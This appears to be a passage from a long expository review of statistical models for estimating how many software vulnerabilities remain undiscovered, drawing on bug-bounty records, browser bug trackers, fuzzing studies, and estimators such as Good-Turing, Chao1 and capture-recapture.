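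They compared the logistic model with four rivals on three operating systems. For Windows 95, which was near the end of its life, only the logistic model passed their test of fit. For Red Hat Linux 6.2, four of the five models passed, and the logistic model had the best score on a measure that penalises extra parameters. For Windows XP, which was still near the height of its popularity and had seen steady discoveries, a simpler model in which the discovery rate changes linearly did best.

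However, models that fitted the same data could disagree enormously about the total:

| System | Known vulnerabilities | Logistic total | Goel-Okumoto total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 50 | 49 | 5,630 (failed the test of fit) |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 118 | 125 | 5,630 |
| Windows XP | 88 | 108 | 5,629 |

For Windows XP, both curves passed the test, yet one implied that about 20 vulnerabilities were left to find and the other implied more than 5,500. Goel-Okumoto also gave almost the same total for three very different systems, which suggests that the data had not determined the total and the fitted curve was effectively a straight line. The test was also easy to pass because it compared cumulative counts.

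Alhazmi and Malaiya accept that a good fit does not guarantee good forecasts. In a companion study, they found that forecasts improved when they had more data and when they used the density of vulnerabilities in earlier versions to limit the parameters.

Nguyen and Massacci's *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) fitted six models to 58 data sets from 17 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome. The logistic model's three phases matched the data better than the other models' assumptions did. But no model fit the earliest Firefox versions. Their vulnerability counts levelled off while vulnerabilities remained, then rose again, even after Mozilla had stopped supporting those versions. Newer versions had inherited much of the old code, so people who examined a new version also found vulnerabilities in the old ones.

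Their second study, *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), also tested forecasts, using eight models and 30 browser releases. For young software and forecasts of up to 12 months, a straight line was a better choice than the more complex models. For older software or longer forecasts, the logistic model was best. Massacci and Nguyen argue in a journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), that problems with the usual evaluation method had biased earlier studies.

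For the first year or so after a browser's release, then, these models predicted discoveries no better than assuming that the current rate would continue. That doesn't settle Rescorla's question, since a slow decline in the rate is hard to see in a single year.

### Using testing activity instead of calendar time

To account for changes in how much people search for vulnerabilities, Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed a model that replaces calendar time with an estimate of effort, based on how many computers run the software and for how long. They reported a very good fit but warned that the data can be very hard to collect. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, objected that nobody had shown that searching rises and falls with use. The share of users who look for vulnerabilities can differ between products and change over time, for instance when a product is in the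 news.

A team that does its own testing can record its effort directly. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022) did this in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*. They tested OWASP Juice Shop, an online shop made deliberately vulnerable for practice, and found 43 vulnerabilities in eight sessions of about five hours. They used two testing tools, ZAP and Burp Suite, and manual inspection, and logged times for each.

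Their model treats these times as covariates, measured inputs that help explain the outcome. In each session, testers have a baseline chance h of finding a given vulnerability. The model converts the logged times x₁, x₂ and x₃ into a multiplier:

g = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

The chance that the vulnerability stays hidden for the whole session is then (1 − h)^g. If g is 2, the session counts as two ordinary ones. Each β measures how much one activity contributes, so a team could use the model to decide how to divide its time.

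Sorrentino and colleagues fitted eight versions of the model, each with a different formula for h, to the first seven sessions and forecast the total number of vulnerabilities after the eighth session. The best version was off by 0.3. The logistic model was off by 2.4 when it used elapsed time and by 1.3 when it used the combined time logged for the three activities.

This is weak evidence that the approach works. The best version has six parameters and only seven data points, and five of the eight versions forecast worse than the logistic model with logged time. Only one session was available to test the forecasts. The times are also a doubtful measure of effort, since they total between 51 seconds and 15 minutes per five-hour session. For manual inspection, the team repeated the steps that led to each vulnerability and timed the repeat. Sessions with more discoveries therefore tend to have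 more recorded effort, which makes it easier for the model to match the counts. A fairer trial would log all the time spent searching, including searches that found nothing.

### Which results survive Ozment's criticism?

Ozment argued in 2007 that most work on vulnerability discovery models was theoretically unsound. Researchers didn't agree on what counted as one vulnerability. If a programmer copies faulty code into another part of a program, some would count one vulnerability and others two. The models also use report dates instead of discovery dates, which are often secret.

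Ozment argued that vulnerability data seldom satisfy the models' usual assumptions of steady effort, independent discoveries and a fixed product. Researchers also assume that data from testing represent later use, although attackers try inputs that ordinary users never would. Ozment also held that a model must first fit the data, but that its most important test is whether it forecasts accurately. Rescorla's curves for another version of Red Hat Linux, 6.2, fitted the data, but Rescorla had not tested their forecasts.

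This criticism applies most to the logistic results. Alhazmi and Malaiya took vulnerabilities from public databases without checking that the discoveries were independent, and they ignored patches within each version. The S-shaped curve may fairly describe how reports accumulate over a product's life, but an analyst can't tell from the curve alone how much of the final flattening comes from a shrinking supply of vulnerabilities and how much from declining interest in finding them.

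Rescorla also ignored patches within versions and had no measure of effort. The data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, as Rescorla concluded, but the tests had too little statistical power to support the stronger suggestion that finding vulnerabilities hardly reduces the number left.

Ozment and Schechter's finding that reports of foundational vulnerabilities declined is the most reliable. They knew when each vulnerability entered the code, so later additions could not distort the count. They also merged closely related discoveries, although Ozment later found that discoveries of some types were still not independent. This probably does not overturn the result, because the drop from 58 to 28 would be unlikely by chance even if discoveries had typically come in pairs.

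Ozment had reason to think that more people were searching for vulnerabilities in 2002 than in 1997, which would make depletion a more likely explanation for a decline in reports. But most of the second half of the record comes after 2002, and nobody measured how many people were still examining OpenBSD's old code or how hard they looked. Depletion plausibly explains the decline, but we can't tell from the record how much of the decline was due to people searching less.

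The short-term forecasts have a similar limit. Ozment argued that a model without data on search effort can at best describe discovery under the conditions at the time. The forecast of 42.5 days would have become unreliable if the number of searchers had doubled or their tools had become much better.

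## What do bug-bounty records show about discovery over time?

In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers to find vulnerabilities, or bugs, in its products. It publishes a table of rewards and a list of the products they may test, known as the scope. Researchers search whenever they like and report what they find. The company's engineers then check that each bug is real, new and in scope.

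Bounty records include the date of each bug report, who sent it and what the company paid. HackerOne (2026), a platform that hosts bounties for many companies, based its latest annual report on 92,194 valid bug reports and $89.1 million in payments.

Bug-bounty records seldom include the hours people spent searching, and someone who searches for a month and finds nothing may not appear in them. Unsuccessful submissions are a rough sign of effort. In December 2025, Wordfence (2026), which runs a bounty for WordPress software, counted 149 submissions in scope, 329 out of scope, 198 rejected and 83 duplicates. But the effort behind each submission changes over time. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% the following spring.

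Bug-bounty records also undercount rediscoveries. When two people find the same bug independently, only the first gets paid, as *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) explains, so anyone who suspects that a bug is already known has little reason to report it.

### A surge, then a slow decline

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes had paid by February 2016. Most programmes had a surge of discoveries within weeks of launch, and this accounted for the majority of their bugs. Afterwards, the weekly number of discoveries fell roughly in proportion to

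t^(−0.4)

where t is the time since launch. This is the power law of Duane and Crow with β = 0.6.

At this pace, the discovery rate halves each time a programme's age grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. A programme that is four weeks old would reach half its current rate at week 23 and a quarter at week 128. HackerOne had opened 26 months before the data ended, so the data are too short to show that second halving. The exponent has a margin of error of ±0.04, which gives a range of 4.8 to 6.9 for the factor.

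The decline in bounties is slower than 1/t. Under Brady and colleagues' limit, discoveries from a steady search of a fixed pool cannot decline this slowly in the long run. So either the decline eventually steepens, or new code and new searchers keep adding discoveries. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people put off tasks and attract one another to a programme.

The exponent describes a typical programme, since each point on the fitted curve is a median across programmes. Some programmes differed considerably. Twitter's discovery rate was almost constant, while the rate for VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues mention marketing, media attention and changes to the programmes as possible reasons, but had no data to test them.

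In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson plotted cumulative reports for six programmes and concluded instead that discovery continued at a fairly constant rate after an initial spike. Across all the programmes they studied, the average was 156 valid reports a year. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Under a −0.4 power law, the rate falls by only 15% between the end of a programme's second year and the end of its third, which is hard to see on a cumulative curve. The number of searchers was also growing, which could have hidden a decline in how easily people found bugs. Walshe and Simpson note that HackerOne went from 400 reports a month in 2015 to more than 2,500, while the number of programmes did not quite triple.

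Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's own records from August 2014 to January 2020, including those of private, invitation-only programmes. When they compared each programme with itself over time, every extra month of age reduced its valid reports by about 0.13 a month. A programme at the 75th percentile of age therefore received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th, a large gap given that the median programme received four. In their main models without this adjustment, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. They also had no data on which products each bounty covered. Companies that add products give researchers new bugs to find, so the effect of age on a fixed set of products may be larger.

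### Many researchers with a few bugs each

Maillart and colleagues estimated that programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. In their estimate, the number of bugs found rises as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers.

Most individuals found only a few bugs in any one programme. The number of researchers who found more than 20 bugs was about a third of the number who found more than ten. The distribution also had an upper cut-off, which the article gives as about 40 bugs in one place and about 400 in another. Maillart and colleagues think this pattern supports Brady and colleagues' theory that each tester has particular skills and can find only some of the bugs. If so, a company would gain more by recruiting new people than by keeping the same ones.

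That is plausible, but the data have other explanations. A product with many bugs may attract more researchers. Since the data consist of rewards, h also seems to exclude people who searched and found nothing, which would itself create part of the relationship between researchers and bugs. A researcher may also stop after five bugs because another programme pays better.

Researchers might leave a bug-bounty programme because their expected payoff falls as they find more bugs in it. In Maillart and colleagues' data, a researcher's cumulative reward within a single programme rose as k^1.40 with the number of bugs found, k, but the frequency of researchers reaching k bugs fell as k^(−1.85). Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth bug it is about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff rose slightly,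 as k^0.19, so researchers did better by moving between programmes.

New programmes seemed to draw people away from existing ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each launch in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Younger programmes lost the most, although Maillart and colleagues had expected older ones to.

Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new launches. Their estimate, 0.07 fewer reports per launch, was much smaller than that of Maillart and colleagues. They argue that the earlier result could be biased because companies may join HackerOne when existing programmes are receiving many reports. But that bias would make departures look smaller, so it can't explain the earlier negative effect. The studies also cover different programmes and years, and private programmes may keep a more stable group of researchers.

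### What rediscoveries show in Chromium and Firefox

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the public bug trackers of two web browsers. The data cover 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. These include reports from the developers' own staff and tools. Duplicates made up 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports.

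Where possible, Atefi and colleagues separated bugs in stable releases, which the public uses, from bugs that affected only development releases, which mostly testers use:

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers who reported bugs | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Bugs rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
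| Mean days from first report to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

The study concludes that bugs in stable releases are harder to find than bugs in pre-release versions. In Chromium, bugs in stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside reporters and stayed unpatched 6.5 times as long, yet researchers were only twice as likely to rediscover them. In Firefox, stable releases had 45% more reporters but 29% less time before a patch. These differences roughly cancel out, yet the share of bugs rediscovered was a quarter lower. Both results make sense if testers remove many of the easy bugs before release. The evidence is indirect because a count of reporters does not show how long each person searched.

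Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that easy bugs are limited in number and that others may stay hidden for years. But differences in difficulty alone would not produce this pattern. If each bug had its own constant chance of rediscovery, the daily rate among unpatched bugs would fall only if developers patched the easy ones first. People may also be more likely to find bugs soon after developers introduce them, a possibility Atefi and colleagues raise for Chromium. Several researchers may then be examining the same new code at once, so their discoveries would not be independent.

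Original reports for Chromium rose from 770 in 2010 to 2,742 in 2019 and were at 2,422 in 2021, while those for Firefox fell from an average of about 560 a year between 2012 and 2017 to 268 in 2021. Chromium kept changing while people and automated tools searched it, so its figures do not show that removing bugs was useless. Firefox reports fell among both staff and outsiders, but this does not prove that bugs were running out, because the totals do not measure how hard either group was looking and some of the later reports may not yet have been public.

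Staff and outsiders also found different bugs. In Chromium, 79% of external reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. Staff most often reported errors in the limits of a memory buffer, which can let a program read or write outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. In Firefox, memory-buffer errors were the most common type for both groups, but the groups differed in the severity of the bugs they found and the parts of the browser they examined. One group's discovery curve can therefore flatten while the other group still has many bugs to find.

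The bugs that attackers exploited also differed from those that outside researchers reported. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 exploited bugs in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All of the Chromium bugs affected stable releases, and 71% were of high severity, compared with 45% of external reports. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, where outside researchers seldom reported bugs.

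These samples are small and depend on how researchers identify exploitation. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, searched bug reports for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and counted 170 exploited vulnerabilities, more than four times the later study's figure. Neither study could include bugs that attackers used without anyone noticing.

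### Human crowds and automated fuzzers

Automated searches can slow down much faster than crowds. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compared Maillart and colleagues' result with experiments on black-box mutational fuzzers. These are programs that make random changes to a piece of software's inputs, without examining its code, and watch for crashes. Lohn and Jackson describe both kinds of search with the same formula:

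R = Ct^(−α)

R is the discovery rate, C is the rate in the first week if t is in weeks, and α determines how fast R falls. For the bounty crowd, α was about 0.4. For the fuzzers, it ranged from 2 to 4 depending on the software.

The important threshold is α = 1. Adding up the discoveries from week 1 to week T gives

C(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

If α is above 1, T^(1−α) shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a limit of C/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the total keeps growing for as long as the formula holds.

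They estimate C at about 85.5 for a fuzzer and 6 for a crowd. With α = 3, the middle of the fuzzer's range, the fuzzer's weekly rate drops below the crowd's before the end of week 3. Counting only bugs found after week 1, the crowd's total overtakes the fuzzer's around week 16. By then the fuzzer has found almost all of the 43 bugs it will ever find, while the crowd keeps finding more and reaches about 97 by the end of the year.

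These figures illustrate the mathematics better than they predict a real contest, because Lohn and Jackson took the fuzzer's rate from tests of a video-processing program and the crowd's from typical bounties on other products. The fuzzer ran on a fixed program, while the crowd gained and lost members and companies could change their products during the bounty. So part of the difference in α may come from these conditions rather than from human creativity.

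The fuzzer's limit also covers only the bugs that its random changes can reach, and new code can add more of those bugs. Sivagnanam and colleagues counted 7,505 valid reports from automated tools in Chromium up to early 2021, most of them from Google's ClusterFuzz system. About half of the automated reports concerned the newest development version, compared with 12% of external reports, as one would expect if new code kept adding bugs that the tools could find.

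### Fewer bugs, fewer searchers or weaker incentives

A bounty's discovery rate can fall because fewer bugs remain, because researchers leave, or because the rewards no longer justify as much work. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 20 hours a month on a programme and together find 40 bugs, or one per 50 hours. If the programme yields only 20 bugs a month a year later, you couldn't tell from the bounty records which of these causes was responsible.

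| Illustration (invented numbers) | Researchers | Hours each | Bugs found | Hours per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Later, if bugs are harder to find | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Later, if half the researchers leave | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Later, if rewards attract less work | 100 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Only the hours spent per bug can distinguish the first explanation from the other two, and bounty programs seldom record hours. A count of active researchers could show that some have left, but not that those who stayed are working less.

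A change in rewards can also help separate the causes. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared discoveries before and after the increase, using data from January 2023 to December 2024. They chose this period partly because it came before AI bug-hunting tools became popular and before several competitors raised their own rewards.

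Average payments per bug rose by 177%, and the number of bugs rose by 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. Dividing 37 by 177 gives an elasticity of about 0.2, which means that doubling the payment was associated with about 20% more bugs. Sridhar and Ng had estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for HackerOne.

The response was much stronger for the most valuable bugs. Discoveries in the top tier rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. Their elasticity was 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 32. The elasticity for reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good was 1.3. Two other Google bounties that had not raised their posted rewards showed no significant change in any type of bug.

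Wang and colleagues knew of no significant change in 2024 to the products in scope, so it is unlikely that top-tier bugs had suddenly become ten times as common. Probably many already existed and few people had thought them worth the effort to find. An analyst who had seen only the low discovery rate before July 2024 might have concluded that few such bugs remained, and overlooked the weak incentives to find them.

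The evidence that discoveries rose is stronger for top-tier bugs than for all bugs together. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 was statistically significant for top-tier bugs but not for the total. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October, top-tier discoveries still rose but the total did not.

The number of new researchers joining each month stayed about the same after the increase, but existing researchers turned to more valuable bugs, and a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. Counting researchers would have missed most of this change, so studies that adjust for their number may still mismeasure the effort behind a discovery curve.

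Wang and colleagues also found that total discoveries kept growing up to September 2025, but top-tier and exceptional reports tapered off later in that period. They suggest that such bugs may have become harder to find after researchers found so many in late 2024. Other changes in 2025 could also have affected the reports. Competing companies raised their rewards, and more researchers used AI tools. Google added AI products to the scope of one of the comparison programmes, which made that programme a poor guide to what would have happened anyway. Without data on the hours spent on each product, Wang and colleagues could not separate these effects.

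## When does a falling discovery rate mean that few failures remain?

A falling discovery rate is evidence of few remaining failures only if the search has stayed as strong, and few records include the hours spent searching, which would help show this. Auditors can also check how often they find the same failures again. If they keep finding ones they already know, they have probably found most of what their kind of search can reach, but if nearly every report describes something new, many failures remain, even if reports arrive slowly.

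### The chance that the next find is new

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors file 200 reports of 120 distinct failures. Eighty of the failures appear in only one report each and 25 appear in two. The other 15 are more common and account for the remaining 70 reports. The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next report will describe a new failure at

f₁/n = 80/200 = 0.40

where f₁ is the number of failures seen exactly once and n is the number of reports. To see why this works, shuffle the reports and set one aside. It describes a failure missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 80 that appear once, and the chance of that is 80 in 200. After 199 reports, the chance that the next one would be new was therefore about 0.40, and one more report barely changes it.

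Alan Turing devised the estimator during the Second World War while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compared several ways of putting a range around it. One that did well in their simulations gives this 95% range:

f₁/n ± 1.96 √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n

Here f₂ is the number of failures seen exactly twice. In the illustration, the range runs from 0.29 to 0.51.

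The 0.40 is a share of future finds. The share of failures that remain undiscovered is probably higher, because hidden failures tend to turn up less often than known ones.

The estimator assumes that the reports are independent discoveries from the same kind of search. Rerunning old tests easily breaks this assumption. If the auditors repeated the attacks behind the 80 failures they had seen once, every failure would have at least two reports and the estimate would drop to zero, even though the auditors would have learned nothing about the undiscovered failures. Bounties can make the estimate too high, because researchers have little reason to report duplicates and too many failures appear only once in the records.

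### A minimum for the total

The same counts give a minimum for the total number of failures. The Chao1 estimator is

S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 120 + 80²/(2 × 25) = 248

where S is the number of distinct failures found so far. On this estimate, at least 128 failures remain undiscovered, slightly more than the auditors have found.

The formula follows from comparing the numbers of failures seen never, once and twice. Let λ be the average number of reports that a search of this length would produce for a given failure. If all the rare failures had the same λ, these numbers would be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Here 25 failures were seen twice and 80 were seen once, so λ/2 should equal 25/80, which makes λ 0.625. The number never seen is then 80/0.625, or 128.

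Real failures differ in how hard they are to find. Those seen twice are on average easier to find than those seen once, which are easier than those never seen. The true λ for the hidden failures is therefore below 0.625, so 80/λ is more than 128. This is why Chao1 is a lower bound, apart from chance variation.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that Anne Chao, who proposed the estimator in 1984, thought it unreasonable to give a single best figure for the total. The 0.40 in the illustration could be divided among 128 hidden failures, each with a 0.3% chance of appearing in the next report, or among thousands of much rarer ones. Counting repeats therefore cannot show whether the pool has a long tail of rare failures, a point on which the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models differ.

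### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two audit teams that search the same system separately. Say that team A finds 60 failures, team B finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. Team B has found a quarter of A's failures. If it has also found a quarter of all the failures, its 50 are a quarter of 200:

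60 × 50 / 15 = 200

Together the teams have found 95 distinct failures, which leaves an estimated 105 undiscovered. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is a small number. An overlap of 12 or 18, well within chance variation, would have given an estimated total of 250 or 167 failures.

The method also assumes that team B is no more likely to find the failures team A found than any others. Shared tools break this assumption. Suppose both teams rely on the same collection of attacks, which can reach only 100 of the system's 200 failures. If they still find 60 and 50, the expected overlap doubles to 30 because both teams are drawing from the same 100 failures. The estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, which is correct for the failures the attacks can reach but omits the other 100.

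| Illustration (invented numbers) | Independent searches | Shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on both lists | 15 | 30 |
| Distinct failures found | 95 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 100 |
| Estimated number remaining | 105 | 20 |
| True number remaining | 105 | 120 |

Similar auditors therefore make a system look better examined than it is. Even teams that share no tools tend to find the same easy failures first, which also raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one tests only text prompts and the other only images, their lists may share no failures, in which case the formula gives no finite answer.

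### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' estimators to fuzzers, which test software with randomly altered inputs. Each input counts as one animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. The Good-Turing estimator then estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. An input that causes a crash counts as a different species from one that takes the same path safely. So if no input has caused a crash yet, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will. Böhme uses this limit as a measure of residual risk.

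In one example, Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library called libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and had taken only 95 paths exactly once, which lowered the estimate to 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path also fell, from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, even though new paths were estimated to be less likely, because waits between discoveries vary enormously by chance.

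The estimates of the total were less reliable. Chao1 implied that after 12 hours AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach, and after 24 hours 98%. The second figure corresponds to a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, without ever finding a crash.

Böhme then tested six programs with ten 100-hour runs each. For four of them, Chao1 took at most 12 hours to come within 10% of the total estimated at 100 hours. For OpenSSL and libxml2, it took 48 hours. Because the benchmark was itself an estimate, the test showed that the estimates stabilized but not that they were accurate. In the libxml2 runs, the fuzzer found about 1,000 more paths between hours 48 and 100, yet the estimated share of paths found fell from 67% to 66% because the estimated total also rose. When Böhme extended these runs to 800 hours, the fuzzer found about 3,200 more paths.

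A simple rule based on a lull in discoveries would have done worse. AFL can optionally end a run after a full cycle of tests finds no new path, provided it has already completed about 100 cycles. Böhme found that this rule would have stopped the OpenSSL runs after six hours, when the fuzzer had found 1,041 paths on average, compared with 1,444 by hour 100.

Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long runs on 32 programs. The amount of code covered always seemed to level off when plotted on an ordinary time axis, but on a logarithmic one it did so for only one program. For 22 of the others, the logarithmic plot was a straight line, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same amount of newly covered code. In such a run, the discovery rate falls roughly as 1/t, yet coverage shows no sign of reaching a limit.

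Liyanage and colleagues also tested seven estimators, including a version of Chao1, on six widely used programs. After a day of testing the video program ffmpeg, the fuzzer had covered an average of 15,296 blocks of code, and the estimators put the total between 15,362 and 17,237. After a week, it had covered 22,555. They call such estimates "false peaks", after the points that mountaineers mistake for the summit.

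Estimates of the total can also be too high. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators often overestimate it, and that models that described the data more closely did not give better estimates.

One reason for false peaks is that many fuzzers learn by keeping inputs that reach new code and building on them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error can therefore rise during a run. Human auditors learn too. A team that has found nothing for a week may discover a new type of attack and then find a dozen failures with it.

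The estimates also cover only failures that a person or a tool can detect. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an input that lets an attacker gain extra privileges. A fuzzer could generate this input without reporting a failure, because a tool that detects memory errors would not flag it.

### Spring's objections

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that methods like those used to count fish do not work for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the discoveries are not statistically independent.

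The first objection matters a great deal for Chao1. In the example of the 200 reports, two reviewers might disagree about only 20 pairs of reports. A strict reviewer splits ten of the failures seen twice into 20 seen once. A lenient reviewer leaves those ten as they are and merges 20 of the failures seen once into ten seen twice.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Distinct | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance next is new | Minimum total |
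|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 120 | 80 | 25 | 0.40 | 248 |
| Strict reviewer | 130 | 100 | 15 | 0.50 | 463 |
| Lenient reviewer | 110 | 60 | 35 | 0.30 | 161 |

The number of distinct failures changes by less than a tenth in either direction, but the strict reviewer's minimum is almost three times the lenient one's. The Good-Turing estimate varies less. Auditors can limit the effect of such differences by choosing a rule before they start counting and publishing the estimate under a strict and a lenient version of it. A common rule treats two crashes as one vulnerability if a single fix removes both, but Spring notes that people can then disagree about what counts as a single fix. Böhme's approach largely avoids this disagreement because software identifies the paths automatically, though a new path is seldom a vulnerability.

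Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address part of the second objection. When an input reaches an unexplored region of a program, it may cover a thousand new blocks of code at once, and the usual method counts each block as a separate item seen once. In their hypothetical example, the hundredth test raises the number of such items from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Adapting a method for analysing Chinese poetry, they instead count the tests that contain at least one item seen once. Three of the hundred tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

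Across eight programs, the median error of the new estimator was about a fifth of the older one's. Lee and Böhme also tested both on four programs with known bugs. The new estimator still overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, mainly because most newly covered code contains no bug. The older one overstated it by a factor of more than 100 in every program and more than 3,500 in one. Both estimators' results are useful as cautious upper limits, but they are much too high to predict how often bugs will appear.

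An audit team could apply the same idea by counting sessions rather than individual failures, so a session that yields 12 related failures would count once. This corrects for failures that arrive together, but not for two teams thinking alike or using the same tools. Spring's second objection therefore still applies to capture-recapture, and an estimate based on two similar teams is best treated as a minimum.

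Spring also argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. The argument rests on Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Spring reasons that a general procedure for identifying every vulnerable state would solve this problem, so no such procedure can exist. But the lack of a method that works for all programs does not show that a particular program has many vulnerabilities, or that the next one will be as easy to find as the last. The Good-Turing estimate of how often a given search will find something new is meaningful even if the supply is unlimited.

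### When a declining search still finds everything

Auditors can sometimes find every failure even if they search less and less. Let q_t be the chance that they find a given failure in week t, provided it is still undiscovered. The chance that it survives n weeks is

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ) ≤ exp(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ))

The inequality holds because 1 − q is never more than e^(−q). *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses this bound to work out when repeated testing and repair will eventually protect an AI system. If the sum of the weekly chances of finding a failure grows without limit, the chance that the failure survives shrinks to zero, so the auditors are certain to find it eventually.

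Weekly chances that fall as 1/t meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, but chances that fall as 1/t² do not, because their sum is finite. If the search starts in week 2, the product on the left through week n is exactly 1/n for the first pattern and (n + 1)/(2n) for the second. The second product never falls below a half, so a failure can survive forever. The finite sum alone doesn't prove this, because the bound only limits survival from above.

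| Chance that a failure is still undiscovered after | Weekly chance 1/t | Weekly chance 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | 10% | 55% |
| Week 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Week 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

These are the chances of finding one particular failure, whereas the 1/t decline that Adams saw at IBM was in the overall discovery rate. Even a steady search can produce that decline.

A failure that auditors are certain to find eventually may still go undiscovered for a long time. For example, if their chance of finding it in week t is 0.1/t, it still has about a 50% chance of being undiscovered after 1,000 weeks.

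If the audit budget keeps shrinking, the yearly chances of finding a failure can add up to a finite total. For example, if auditors have a 20% chance of finding each remaining failure in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, halving every year, the chances add up to only 0.4 and about 65% of the failures will never be found. The discovery curve will flatten almost completely even though most of the failures remain.

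Majumdar and Chavan draw a similar lesson for organisations that use several discovery methods. A method that can find an attack may still contribute too little if people use it too rarely. Their guarantee also assumes that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them.

### Telling depletion from a weaker search

To check whether discoveries are falling only because effort is, auditors can set aside a fixed number of hours each month for the same mix of people and tools, and plot the discoveries from those hours separately. If this curve also flattens, falling effort is not the explanation. The failures this search can find may be running out, or the auditors may be tired or repeating themselves.

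A second team helps to separate these possibilities if it uses different methods and doesn't see the earlier findings until it has finished. Suppose the first team found only one new failure in its last 20 hours, and the second team reports 12 failures in its first 20 hours. If ten of the 12 are already known, it is more plausible that few failures remain. If only two are known, the first team had exhausted its own approach, and many failures remain.

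Planted failures test the search more directly. Someone outside the audit team adds known failures to a test copy of the system without telling the auditors where they are. Suppose the auditors find 30 of 40 planted failures, or 75%. If they have also found 60 genuine failures, and genuine ones are equally hard to find, the estimated total is 60/0.75 = 80 genuine failures, with 20 still to be found.

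That last condition is hard to meet, because people can plant only the kinds of failure they can think of. If the auditors have actually found only half of the genuine failures, the total is 120 and 60 remain. Results on easy cases can also be misleading. Liyanage and colleagues tested their estimators on five very small programs whose totals they could establish. After an unreliable start, all but one of the estimators came within about 15% of the total on average. The same estimators missed the total for ffmpeg by a wide margin.

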